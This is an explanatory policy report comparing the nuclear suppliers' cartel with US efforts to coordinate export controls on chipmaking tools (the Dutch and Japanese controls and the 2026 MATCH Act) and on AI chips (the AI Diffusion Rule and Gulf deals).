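Gheorghe explains the whole record by asking when powerful countries can get sellers to cooperate. She calls these countries "thwarters" because they want to stop others from getting nuclear weapons. Their best tool is a cartel, a group of suppliers that agree on what they will sell and on what terms. A cartel is easiest to run when one country dominates the world, harder when two do, and hardest when there are several major powers. Intense rivalry adds to the difficulty, because each power may put hurting its rival or winning a client ahead of maintaining the cartel.

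To test this, Gheorghe identified the suppliers of 774 research reactors, 671 power reactors and 254 enrichment or reprocessing plants. The sources included material in eight languages from 20 archives.

| Period | Relations between the great powers | Control of the market | New nuclear-armed countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945–74 | Two superpowers in intense rivalry | No effective cartel | Seven |
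| 1975–90 | Two superpowers, with milder rivalry | The suppliers' group restricts enrichment and reprocessing sales | Two |
| 1991–2014 | The United States dominates | A stronger group with full-scope safeguards | One, while South Africa gave up its weapons |

The count alone is weaker evidence than it looks. Gheorghe lists eight countries whose weapons programmes got some help from the nuclear market, and the United States and Britain are not among them. Without those two, the first period has five new nuclear powers in 30 years, or one every six years, and the second has two in 16 years, or one every eight. These cases are too few to show much of a slowdown after 1974, though the difference after 1991 is larger.

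The trade data are more persuasive. Sales of enrichment and reprocessing plants fell steeply after the suppliers' group formed, and the few later sales came with strict safeguards. No country that began seeking a bomb between 1975 and 1990 got one. The two exceptions after 1991, North Korea and Iran, also fit the theory because both obtained enrichment technology from Pakistan, which was outside the group. North Korea built a bomb, and Iran came close to being able to build one.

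The evidence from her case studies is more mixed. India's purchases fit the theory best, because the documents show officials using one offer to improve another. In South Korea, much of the pressure came from an American threat to end support for the country's reactors. Romania extracted a small amount of plutonium in 1985, seven years after its French purchase, and gave up its ambitions only after a revolution overthrew Ceaușescu in 1989. Gheorghe argues that a tighter market left the new government with no practical way to continue, but that government may not have wanted a bomb.

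### Treaties, lessons and allies as rival explanations

Early (2020), in *Article Review 136*, thinks the growing strength of treaties and norms more easily explains the same decline in the number of countries seeking a bomb. The NPT was followed by regional bans on nuclear weapons, the 1996 treaty against nuclear tests and a 2004 UN Security Council resolution that required every country to adopt export controls. These built up regardless of the balance of power, so the number would have fallen even if the great powers had not managed the market well.

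Early also suggests that suppliers learned from experience. In the 1950s the United States promoted nuclear technology abroad without fully understanding the danger, and governments became more careful after India's test shocked them. If this is right, they will probably never again sell enrichment and reprocessing technology as freely as they did at first, even if relations between the great powers deteriorate badly.

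A third explanation concerns why countries want nuclear weapons. Monteiro and Debs argue in *The Strategic Logic of Nuclear Proliferation* that a state is willing to build them only when it faces a grave threat and no ally offers reliable protection. South Korea fits this account too, since it began its programme when it came to doubt American protection. Gheorghe sets aside this question and studies what countries can obtain once they have decided to try.

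These explanations overlap, so it is hard to tell how much the suppliers' group achieved alone. Its full-scope rule relied on the treaty's inspectors, and the norm against selling enrichment plants came partly from the group's own meetings. As Early points out, the clearest test is still to come. Gheorghe predicts that enrichment sales and proliferation will rise as the United States, China and Russia compete, while the other accounts predict that they will not.

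### Russia, China and the Saudi agreement

Russia builds more power reactors abroad than any other country and has about two-fifths of the world's enrichment capacity. Since 2010 it has offered contracts, such as the one in Turkey, under which it builds, owns and operates a plant, supplies the fuel and takes care of the waste. The buyer gets electricity without learning much about sensitive technology, so these contracts serve both Russia's commercial interest and its interest in non-proliferation. China had not committed to similar limits when Gheorghe wrote in 2019.

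Gheorghe has since expanded the argument into a book, *Market of Doom*. According to the bookseller Woodslane's description, more than 30 states have sought the bomb and only ten have got it, and the book warns that the conditions that once helped them are returning. The description also lists Iraq among the latecomers that faced coordinated discipline among suppliers, which is hard to reconcile with Iraq's success in buying uncontrolled dual-use goods until 1991.

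Saudi Arabia is the current test of shared export conditions. In the 2019 article, Gheorghe called it the only country still trying to get within reach of a bomb, and expected it to play sellers against one another. Its crown prince said in 2018 that the country did not want a bomb but would quickly follow if Iran built one.

In 2009 the United Arab Emirates (UAE) gave up enrichment and reprocessing in return for American nuclear cooperation, and accepted the Additional Protocol. American officials called these terms the "gold standard". Saudi Arabia refused them for more than a decade.

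In July 2026 the United States and Saudi Arabia signed a nuclear agreement without these conditions. The Arms Control Association (2026), a Washington group that opposes the deal, says it includes a path to enriching uranium up to 20%. Instead of adopting the Additional Protocol, Saudi Arabia accepts extra inspections only at sites where it cooperates with the United States.

Enrichment in Saudi Arabia depends on a two-year study of whether it would make commercial sense. If the study finds that it would, American companies might build and run the plant to keep Saudi Arabia from acquiring the technology. If not, Saudi Arabia could enrich uranium alone or with another partner after ten years, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in *Trump Adds Conditions to U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Deal* (Davenport, 2026). The United States has never before supplied enrichment technology under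 a cooperation agreement.

The commercial reasons are clear. Al-Monitor (2026) reports that the deal would last about 30 years and cover Westinghouse reactors worth tens of billions of dollars. Saudi Arabia had already invited bids for its first two reactors from Russian, Chinese, French and South Korean companies. The new agreement provides for a mutually approved list of qualified suppliers, which seems designed to favour American firms. The administration also argues that the deal strengthens non-proliferation. This argument has some merit, since American companies working in Saudi Arabia would know more about its programme than if Russia or China had won the work. The superpowers reasoned similarly when they competed to sell to India.

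All four rival bidders come from countries in the suppliers' group, so Saudi Arabia was not turning to sellers without rules. The group's rules for reactor sales require only full-scope safeguards, and Saudi Arabia negotiated an agreement on these with the IAEA in 2024. The United States had been asking for more than the other members did, as it had in 1978.

The group does have a common rule for enrichment. Since 2011 it has told members to sell enrichment technology only to countries that have the Additional Protocol, or that have other suitable IAEA safeguards until they adopt it. The Trump administration could say that its inspection arrangement, which the IAEA's board must approve, meets the second condition. But that condition is for countries that are moving toward the Additional Protocol, and the agreement does not require Saudi Arabia to adopt it. The United States pushed for the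 2011 rule, and it will weaken that rule if the deal goes ahead on these terms.

President Trump has said that the deal depends on Saudi Arabia joining the Abraham Accords, under which several Arab countries recognised Israel, but the agreement's text contains no such condition. AGSI's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026) reported on 3 December that the agreement should take effect later that month, although the Congress elected in November could make it hard to carry out.

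The concession to Saudi Arabia gives the UAE grounds to ask for the same, because the UAE's 2009 agreement with the United States entitles it to terms as good as those given to any other Middle Eastern country without nuclear weapons. The UAE had already said in 2015, after a nuclear deal left Iran with enrichment plants, that it no longer felt bound by its own promise not to enrich uranium.

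## Getting the Netherlands and Japan to restrict chipmaking tools

The United States took less than four months to reach an understanding with the Netherlands and Japan on restricting sales of the machines that make advanced computer chips, while the nuclear suppliers took 17 years to agree that buyers must open all their facilities to inspectors. The United States had fewer sellers to persuade, and all of them relied on American technology.

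The Netherlands and Japan introduced their own controls in 2023, and in December 2024 the United States exempted them from a tougher American rule. But a bill in the US Congress, the MATCH Act, would apply American restrictions to allies' companies if their governments did not match them within 150 days. The Dutch government is trying to stop the bill.

These measures are meant to keep China from making the most advanced chips. They aren't safety rules, since they don't require a chipmaker or an AI developer to test a product, accept an audit or report an accident. But the United States has used access to its technology to bring other governments into a common policy, and a government trying to spread AI safety rules might try the same method.

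### The companies that make the tools

A factory builds a chip in dozens of layers on a disc of silicon. For each layer, machines lay down a thin film, print a pattern on it with light, etch away the unwanted material and check the result. Each step needs a specialised machine, and a handful of companies in three countries make most of the best ones.

| Company | Country | Main products |
|---|---|---|
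| ASML | Netherlands | Lithography machines, which print the patterns |
| ASM International | Netherlands | Machines that deposit films one layer of atoms at a time |
| Tokyo Electron | Japan | Machines that apply and develop the light-sensitive coating, deposit films and etch |
| Nikon and Canon | Japan | Lithography machines, though not the most advanced kind |
| Screen | Japan | Cleaning machines |
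| Applied Materials | United States | Deposition and many other tools |
| Lam Research | United States | Etching and deposition tools |
| KLA | United States | Inspection and measurement tools |

ASML is the only company that sells extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which print the finest patterns. The next best are immersion machines, which use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light and print through a thin layer of water. ASML makes most of these too. A chipmaker without EUV can still produce fairly advanced chips by printing each layer several times on an immersion machine, though this takes longer and more of the chips are faulty. Chinese companies have done this, so the argument over exports has moved from EUV to DUV machines.

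ASML depends on Zeiss in Germany for optics and on Cymer, a San Diego company it bought in 2013, for light sources. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* points out that all the Dutch and Japanese tools, including Tokyo Electron's, rely on some American technology. This gives the United States leverage as a supplier over the companies that make them. But no American company makes lithography machines comparable to ASML's, so Washington can't keep those machines from China unless its allies cooperate or it gains control over what their companies sell.

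### The EUV sale of 2019

In 2018 the Dutch government licensed ASML to ship an EUV machine to a customer in China. It could legally have refused, because EUV machines were on the control list of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 countries that coordinates controls on goods with both civilian and military uses.

President Trump's first administration pressed the Dutch to stop ASML from selling an EUV machine to China. American officials reportedly also looked for a way to block the sale themselves, but the machine contained too little American content. US law normally covered foreign-made products bound for China only if controlled American parts and technology made up more than 25% of their value. The Dutch let the export licence lapse in 2019. ASML has never delivered an EUV machine to China (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*).

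The Dutch therefore cooperated when Washington apparently had no legal way to force them. Cooperating also cost ASML little, since chipmakers elsewhere wanted every EUV machine it could build.

### American controls first, allied controls later

On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted exports of AI chips and chipmaking tools to China. Companies needed a licence to supply American tools or parts to a Chinese factory making advanced chips. The rule covered processors of the 16- or 14-nanometre generation or more advanced, and set separate limits for the two main kinds of memory chip. It also barred American citizens and residents from helping such factories without a licence, even if they worked for a foreign company. ASML told its American staff to stop serving customers in China.

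American toolmakers lost sales at once, while their Dutch and Japanese competitors could go on selling. In Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment, groups did better when they had to gather enough partners before linking trade to the shared goal. The United States moved before it had gathered those partners. This showed that it would accept losses itself, but it also gave the allies' companies a reason to hope their governments would delay.

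On 27 January 2023 officials from the United States, the Netherlands and Japan reached an understanding in Washington but published no text. Secrecy helped each government present the result as its own decision, as it had with the nuclear suppliers' first meetings in London.

| Date | Government | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 23 July 2023 | Japan | Licences required for 23 types of tool, including some for cleaning, deposition, etching and lithography |
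| 1 September 2023 | Netherlands | Licences required for ASML's more advanced immersion machines and some deposition tools |
| 17 October 2023 | United States | Announces that American law will cover some older immersion machines, unless the exporting country controls them |
| 7 September 2024 | Netherlands | Licences required for two of those older models |
| 2 December 2024 | United States | Announces wider controls on foreign-made tools, with an exemption for 33 countries |

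Neither the Japanese nor the Dutch rules name China. Japan eased licensing for exports to 42 countries and regions, but not to China. The Netherlands used a provision of EU law that lets a member state control goods outside the EU's common list for reasons of public security. The Dutch trade minister told parliament in March 2023 that the government wanted to prevent undesirable uses of Dutch technology, including military ones, and to preserve the country's technological lead.

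The rules did not hurt ASML's business at first. China's share of its sales rose from about 14% in 2022 to about 36% in 2024, as Chinese companies bought the machines that were still legal. C in the joining calculation, the cost of compliance, was therefore small while the two governments were deciding. These purchases also meant the controls slowed China less than their designers had hoped.

### How American law can cover a Dutch machine

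American export law is extraterritorial. It covers some goods made entirely abroad, even when both the seller and the buyer are foreign. One test is the share of American content, and its 25% threshold had protected ASML's EUV sale. The other is the foreign direct product rule, which lets the United States require a licence for a product with no American parts if a company made it with certain American technology or software, or in a factory whose main equipment comes from such technology.

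The United States used the rule in 2020 against Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that made Huawei's most advanced chips, used American machines, so it needed American permission to keep supplying Huawei. TSMC stopped, and Taiwan's government did not have to pass a law, because the company could replace Huawei's orders but not its American machines.

If a toolmaker ignored the rule, the United States could fine it, seize its assets or cut it off from American technology, according to ChinaTalk. Losing American technology would probably be the most serious penalty for ASML, which can't easily replace its American components. But crippling ASML would also hurt American chipmakers, which need its machines.

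In October 2023 the Commerce Department lowered the US-content threshold to zero for certain immersion machines going to advanced Chinese factories, unless the exporting country had put the machine on its own control list. The Dutch controls did not cover two ASML models, the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i, so ASML had to ask the US government for permission to ship them to those factories. The Netherlands added both models to its list in September 2024, and ASML then applied to the Dutch government instead.

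The December 2024 rule made this exception more widely available. It extended the foreign direct product rule to many more chipmaking tools bound for China, but exempted exports from 33 countries listed in an annex, including Japan and the Netherlands. The Commerce Department said it exempted these countries because they had their own controls or were expected to adopt them. South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore, Malaysia and Israel were not on the list, so tools made there needed American licences.

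This kind of exemption gives governments more reason to join. A government that refuses to restrict its exports normally keeps the sales, which is G, the gain from staying free of the rule. But if the United States will block the same sales anyway, refusing protects few of them. By adopting its own controls, the government at least keeps the power to decide on licences. The United States gives up almost nothing by offering the exemption, as long as the allied controls are about as strict as its own. The offer only works if the ally believes Washington would apply the rule, because otherwise the ally still gains by refusing.

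### Why the two governments agreed

Three explanations compete: shared worries about China, the American threat, and the wish to keep licensing at home.

The EUV decision supports the first, because the Dutch acted when American law apparently didn't cover the machine. But they had more than their own security judgment to consider. The Netherlands and Japan both depend on the United States for their defence, and a government in that position may give way without an explicit threat.

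The first Japanese and Dutch controls, in 2023, are harder to interpret. Both governments knew from the Huawei case what the United States could do, but Washington had not yet extended its law to the specific machines. The three governments published no agreement, so it is impossible to tell how much U.S. officials relied on threats.

The Dutch change of September 2024 is the best evidence for the exemption. American law had already covered the two ASML models for almost a year when the Dutch government imposed its own controls on them. The government cited security and may well have meant it, but the change also returned a decision about Dutch exports to the Netherlands. Members of the nuclear suppliers' group had no similar offer in 1978, when Congress demanded full-scope safeguards. They could sell where the Americans would not, as France did when it agreed in 1982 to fuel India's Tarapur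 power station.

### What the MATCH Act would require

Members of both parties introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act in April 2026. Its supporters mainly object that allied companies can still sell China things that American companies can't. The Vandenberg Coalition's *PRIMER* (2026) describes this as a gap in the controls, and FDD Action's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) also calls on Congress to close it. Both are advocacy groups that favour the bill.

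Senator Ricketts, one of the sponsors, also made a commercial argument, saying that weaker allied rules put "American companies last" (Office of Senator Ricketts, 2026). In the same release, Andy Kim, a Democratic co-sponsor, stressed diplomacy and a common approach with allies.

The U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) sets out a timetable that would start when the bill became law:

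- **Within 60 days**, the Commerce and State Departments list the tools and Chinese factories that the act covers.
- **Within 90 days**, they brief Congress on their talks with allies and on incentives that might help.
- **Within 150 days**, the United States tightens controls on its own companies, and officials certify whether each ally has done the same.
- **If an ally has not**, and officials certify that diplomacy has failed, the Commerce Department applies American controls to that country's exports and to the servicing of its machines in China.

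Officials could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, if the ally was taking verifiable steps and the defence and energy secretaries agreed, giving an ally at most 240 days. That limit is much stricter than the 1978 law on nuclear exports, under which presidents excused Europe every year until 1996. The bill would reduce the Commerce Department's discretion, as Tom's Hardware noted in its headline, *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*.

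The controls would cover tools that China can't make in large enough numbers to meet 75% of demand, or at a quality close to the market leader's. They would include at least every immersion DUV machine and some etching and deposition tools. Allies would have to refuse licences as a matter of policy, but the Netherlands prefers to decide case by case. The countrywide ban on sales to China would exempt existing foreign-owned factories, which should help South Korean and Taiwanese chipmakers with plants there.

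"Servicing" covers repairs, software updates, training and even advice by phone or computer. This would affect machines that ASML sold legally years ago.

The bill would also make it very hard for a toolmaker to escape American law by redesigning its products. The law would cover a machine with any American content, or with a chip presumably designed or made with American technology. The chip rule alone could cover almost any modern machine with electronics.

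The U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026) names 15 Chinese companies in its opening statement, while the U.S. Senate version names five. The whole House act would expire after five years. It is also more automatic, since officials would list the allies that had not complied and then impose the controls. Under the Senate version, they would first have to certify that diplomacy had failed and that more delay would materially harm American security. An administration that wanted to avoid a fight with the Netherlands might use that requirement to hold off on the controls.

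Neither version rewards cooperation. The Senate version calls an agreement with positive incentives the "best and most sustainable path" but provides no money or new market access. If an ally later adopted its own controls, the United States could lift the American ones, but it would have to restore them within 60 days of finding that the ally had weakened its rules. In practice, this would make the December 2024 exemption conditional on a much longer list of demands.

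China has no similar way to regain access. The ozone treaty lifted its trade bans for any outsider that obeyed the rules, and the nuclear suppliers sell to countries that accept inspections. Under the MATCH Act, a Chinese chipmaker could not regain its supplies by accepting inspections or promising to avoid military work. The controls recruit allies, but they give China no reason to change its behaviour and a strong reason to develop its own tools.

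### What the Dutch and the EU object to

The Dutch government objects mainly to the United States deciding what Dutch companies may export. A foreign ministry spokesperson told POLITICO that extraterritorial measures were "unacceptable between partners", according to Stanciuc. Dutch ministers had gone to Washington twice by June. That month, NL Times' *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions* (2026) described the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, as mainly irritated after the talks.

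The Dutch campaign against the MATCH Act grew in late November. On 26 November, ANP's *Kabinet over Match Act* (2026) reported that the cabinet would not let others dictate to the Netherlands. ANP's *Kamer roept Amerikaans Congres op om Match Act niet aan te nemen* (2026) reported that the lower house of parliament urged Congress the same day not to pass the bill "in this form", which leaves room for a different bill. The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026) reported that parliament then wrote to American lawmakers, arguing that Washington risked undermining the technological advantage it wanted to protect.

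In Paris on 2 December, Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the bill "extremely unwise". President Emmanuel Macron, appearing with him, said Europe must show solidarity when a member comes under economic pressure. Chen (2026) collected these and other European statements, many from Reuters and Bloomberg, in *US bid to extend China tech curbs 'comes at allies' expense'*. The article appeared in the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper with an obvious interest in the dispute.

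The European Commission has sided with the Netherlands. Its trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said on 30 November that "controls between allies must be agreed, not imposed". He added that European controls worked and that "there is no leakage". His point about leakage doesn't quite answer the bill's sponsors, who object mostly to sales that Dutch and Japanese law allows.

Europeans have discussed countermeasures without committing to any. France's trade minister, Nicolas Forissier, said that all the EU's instruments remained available, but that Paris would not "react impulsively". Sjoerdsma said a joint European response would be important if the bill passed. Two existing EU laws seem most relevant:

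- The Anti-Coercion Instrument, in force since December 2023, lets the EU answer economic pressure on a member state with tariffs and other limits on trade, services or investment.
- The blocking statute of 1996 forbids European companies to comply with certain foreign laws that the EU has listed. If the EU added the MATCH Act, ASML could obey either the American law or the European one, but not both.

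The blocking statute would put the company at the centre of the dispute, which is probably a reason for caution. The Anti-Coercion Instrument would hurt the United States more directly, but Washington might retaliate against other European industries, much as it threatened tariffs over the EU's technology rules.

Japan has as much reason to worry as the Netherlands, since the bill would also affect Canon, Nikon and Tokyo Electron. Yet its government seems to have said little in public. Japan relies heavily on American protection and has no group like the EU behind it, so quiet talks suit it. It may still oppose the bill, but its public silence leaves the Netherlands to lead the opposition.

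### What ASML could lose

China accounted for 29.1% of ASML's sales in 2025, or about €9.5 billion, and the company expects about 20% in 2026. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimates that up to $9 billion of sales are at risk. Roger Dassen, ASML's finance chief, warned that a full ban on servicing could cut revenue by 14–15% and operating income by 16–17%, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). Based on 2025 revenue of €32.7 billion, the lost revenue would be almost €5 billion a year.

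Dassen's estimate looks high for servicing alone. Servicing and upgrades brought in about 25% of ASML's revenue in 2025. If Chinese customers accounted for 29% of that business, as they did of total sales, their servicing and upgrades would make up only about 7% of ASML's revenue. The estimate probably also includes sales of new machines, because few customers would buy a machine that nobody could maintain.

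The Dutch are being asked to give up servicing, which is also where a stricter rule might achieve the most. IO+ reported that two Chinese memory chipmakers, CXMT and YMTC, had stockpiled enough DUV machines for three years of expansion, so a ban on new sales would have little effect on them for a while. Without ASML's maintenance, the share of chips from Chinese factories that work would fall within 12–18 months.

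ASML argues that the bill would backfire. Dassen said that limiting sales would only push Chinese companies to build their own tools faster. In Nieuws.nl's *ASML kritisch op Amerikaans exportverbod* (2026), he said he hoped American politicians would see after the November elections that the bill was a bad idea. ASML has a commercial motive for this argument, but Clayton and colleagues' model also predicts that targets respond to a threatened cut-off by moving production home. The argument is stronger against new restrictions on ordinary machines than against the EUV ban, since China already had strong reason to develop its own EUV machine.

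Each side thinks the other gets the better deal. The bill's sponsors see American toolmakers losing orders to foreign competitors. European critics note that Nvidia, the leading American designer of AI chips, can still sell some advanced chips to China while Washington asks ASML to stop selling older machines there. Both complaints have some merit. Joint controls work best when partners lose roughly equal amounts, but these countries sell different products, so even identical rules would cost them different amounts. The bill addresses the sponsors' complaint by extending the restrictions, but offers the allies nothing to address theirs.

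### The softened bill of 8 December

In July lawmakers moved to put the MATCH Act and two other chip measures into the annual defence bill, which Congress rarely fails to pass. The Chinese government condemned the move as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). By mid-October the full House had passed its version of the defence bill, while the Senate's had only cleared committee (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*).

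Support for the chip measures grew in the autumn after a controversy over the possible smuggling of Nvidia chips to China. The controversy did not involve the Dutch machines, but the MATCH Act was in the same package.

On the morning of 8 December, it looked as if the act might be left out of the defence bill. IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reported that Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, thought the act too broad and said it might be delayed until the next year if lawmakers couldn't amend it in time. The text of the bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), came out that evening and still included a version of the act.

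In *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026), Chris McGuire, who worked on the National Security Council under President Biden, said that lawmakers had softened the MATCH Act but that it would still ban American technology in several advanced tools that companies can now export to China. If he is right, ASML would have to stop using American components in those tools or stop selling them to China, even if Dutch law allowed the sales.

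As of 8 December 2026, the bill still needed approval from the House, which could vote that week, and from the Senate and the president. Sjoerdsma was due in Washington for talks on 9 and 10 December. The softer wording suggests that objections had some effect, though Gallego's comments show that some came from inside Congress. The new wording also gives the Dutch a reason to keep bargaining over which tools the bill covers, even if they can't stop it.

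## Conditions on the export of American AI chips

The United States controls who may buy advanced AI chips and the tools that make them. Its fullest attempt to make chip access depend on other countries' rules was the AI Diffusion Framework, or Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration published in January 2025, a week before leaving office. The rule capped the number of chips most countries could buy and offered to double the cap for governments that brought their export controls and technology security into line with those of the United States.

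The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply. Since then the United States has used separate deals, an international declaration and new licence requirements for five countries. American officials have asked buyers to keep chips away from China, invest in the United States or cut ties with Chinese companies, but they have not made safe AI development a condition of sale.

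### From one deal to a worldwide rule

In 2023 the United States extended its chip controls beyond China to countries including Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, because officials worried that Chinese organisations were renting American chips in foreign data centres or buying them through shell companies. G42, an Emirati technology company, therefore needed licences to buy Nvidia's chips. It got them after months of talks, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI's Global Spread* (2025). In return it gave up its investments in Chinese firms, removed its Huawei equipment and took Microsoft as a partner.

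Officials saw this as a success, but they couldn't negotiate with every buyer this way. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, replaced much of the bargaining with standard terms. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) divided the world into three groups.

| Group | Members | Access to advanced AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Favoured allies | Australia, Belgium, Britain, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Taiwan | No cap, and generally no licence |
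| Middle group | Most other countries, including India, Israel, Poland, Switzerland, Singapore, Brazil and the Gulf states | Licences up to a national cap, with higher limits for approved data-centre operators |
| Barred group | Macau and 22 countries under American arms embargoes, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea | Almost none, as before |

The bureau chose the favoured allies based on whether their governments had measures to stop technology leaking to other countries, and whether their companies would use AI in ways that served shared security interests. It did not consider how safely their developers built models. Buyers in these countries had to promise not to resell the chips outside the group, and not to rent an outside company enough computing power to train a frontier model.

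The rule also controlled the weights of the most advanced models. A company would need a licence to export the unpublished weights of a model trained with 10²⁶ or more operations, and the bureau would normally refuse one for a destination outside the favoured group. A new foreign direct product rule applied the same controls to models that foreign companies trained abroad on American chips. No existing model had reached the threshold, which would rise as the best models with published weights improved.

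### What a middle-group country could buy

The caps used total processing performance, which combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. Each middle-group country had a cap of 790 million points for 2025–27. *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, a guide by the law firm Perkins Coie, equates this to roughly 50,000 high-end chips, or about 15,800 points each, which is close to the score of Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip of the time.

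| Route | Limit in the rule | Approximate number of H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders without a licence | 26.9 million points per buyer per year | 1,700 a year |
| Ordinary licences, no government agreement | 790 million points for 2025–27 | 50,000 |
| Ordinary licences, with an agreement | Up to 1.58 billion points for 2025–27 | 100,000 |
| One approved local operator | 633 million points in early 2025, rising to 5.06 billion in 2027 | 40,000, rising to 320,000 |

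Suppose a middle-group country wanted its own companies to run 150,000 H100s by the end of 2027. Without an agreement, the bureau would normally approve licences for the first 50,000 and refuse the rest. With an agreement, the country could buy up to 100,000, a third short of its goal.

A single approved operator could reach the goal, because its limit did not count against the national cap and would have passed 170,000 chips by the spring of 2026. A government's signature could add at most 50,000 chips, while approval for one company could add more than six times as many. The rule therefore gave its largest reward for security at particular data centres. But American officials still decided which companies to approve, so good relations between governments would probably have helped.

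Small orders were a possible loophole because they needed no licence and the bureau counted only licensed sales towards the national cap. Ten buyers that each ordered the maximum every year from 2025 to 2027 could together import about 51,000 chips, more than the cap. Carnegie's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) warned that one company could set up several shell organisations to place such orders, and suggested cutting each buyer's yearly limit to about 300 chips.

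To qualify for the larger allowance, a government had to assure the United States that it would protect the chips. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) described the agreements more broadly, as aligning a country's export controls, clean energy and technology security with American policy, but did not mention AI safety laws.

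The offer was probably worth little to many countries. Carnegie noted that most data centres contain far fewer than 50,000 such chips, so a government with modest plans would never reach the cap. For such a country, both L (the loss from exclusion) and B (the value of members' benefits) were small in the joining calculation. The offer mattered most to governments with large ambitions, such as India and the Gulf states, which also had the most to bargain with.

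### The duties of approved operators

The rule offered two kinds of approval. One, the universal approval, was open to companies based in the United States or a favoured ally and covered data centres in every country outside the barred group. An approved company had to give the bureau 180 days' notice before sending chips to a new data centre. It could place no more than 25% of its AI computing power outside the favoured group, and no more than 7% in any one country there. An American company also had to keep at least half of its computing power in the United States.

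Under the 7% limit, an American cloud company with the equivalent of a million H100s could put 70,000 of them in a single middle-group country. Carnegie thought this limit added little protection beyond the 25% limit and the security duties.

Companies from the middle group could apply for a national approval, which covered one country at a time. Applicants had to commit to physical and digital security that American officials could verify, and disclose their business with governments and armed forces in the barred group. They also had to promise not to use the chips to violate human rights, for example through mass surveillance. If one company owned the chips and another ran them, both needed approval.

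Even an approved company could not match the leading developers, because the bureau set the limits for national approvals about 12 months behind the cluster size it expected the most advanced models to need. A company with good security could therefore get close to the frontier, but the largest training runs would stay in the United States and the 18 favoured countries.

### Objections from allies and chipmakers

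Nvidia and Oracle, an American software and cloud company, lobbied hard against the rule. Oracle called it "by far history's worst government technology idea". Both had sales to lose, but they also argued that the limits would push most of the world towards Chinese suppliers. Biden's officials replied that China could not yet export AI chips in large numbers. Huawei did not appear to have built any data centres abroad with its own advanced chips. Carnegie accepted this but added that American leverage might weaken as Chinese production grew.

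*The AI Diffusion Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argued that China could also compete through freely available AI models. Countries in the middle group might turn to these models, and China was the largest contributor of them. The paper added that supporters underrated the harm to countries with data-centre plans, such as Malaysia, which was on course to have the world's third-largest data-centre industry by 2026.

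Allies objected to how the rule ranked them. The favoured group included only 10 of the EU's 27 members, so a company could buy chips freely for a data centre in Germany but not for one in Poland, although both belong to the same single market. On the day the rule came out, the European Commission said that EU countries were an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk, and should be able to buy American chips without limits. India and Israel also complained.

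A middle-group government could double its cap, but the bureau had not explained how it could join the favoured group. Carnegie recommended adding Israel, Poland, Portugal, Switzerland and the rest of the EU to that group, and telling other governments that they could move up to it. It also recommended a higher cap for India, which would have quickly reached the 50,000-chip cap.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and Matt Pottinger, a former adviser to President Trump, praised the rule's approach in the Wall Street Journal. A House of Representatives committee on China also urged the administration to go ahead with it.

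### Why the rule never got a test

The Commerce Department announced the repeal of the AI Diffusion Rule on 13 May 2025. It said the rule would have stifled American innovation, burdened companies with new requirements, and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* reports that the department told its officials not to enforce the rule and promised a replacement.

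Defenders of the rule can fairly say that it was never tested. It took effect on 13 January, but companies did not have to comply until 15 May. No exporter had to refuse an order because a country had reached its cap, so critics cannot point to buyers that the rule drove to China. Governments also had little reason to negotiate, since they knew a new president might remove the limits.

This defence is weaker against the diplomatic objection. Allies complained as soon as they saw which group they were in, and enforcement would not have resolved their complaints. A longer list of favoured allies could have addressed many of them while keeping the caps.

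### Separate deals with the Gulf states

In the same week as the repeal, President Trump visited Saudi Arabia and the UAE and announced agreements on AI. The American and Emirati governments backed a very large AI campus that G42 would build in Abu Dhabi. The UAE promised to align its national security rules with American ones, including protections against diversion, the transfer of chips to buyers the United States had not approved. It also promised to invest in American data centres at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE.

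In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved chip sales to G42 and to Humain, a Saudi state-backed AI company. Each could buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newer GB300 chips if it met security and reporting requirements.

The demand for investment was new. Under the Diffusion Rule, a country could get more chips by protecting them, and Washington mainly wanted to control where they went. From the UAE, the United States also wanted money for its own data centres. This raised C, the cost of compliance, but a wealthy government may also have seen the investment as a benefit, since it would own a share of a growing industry.

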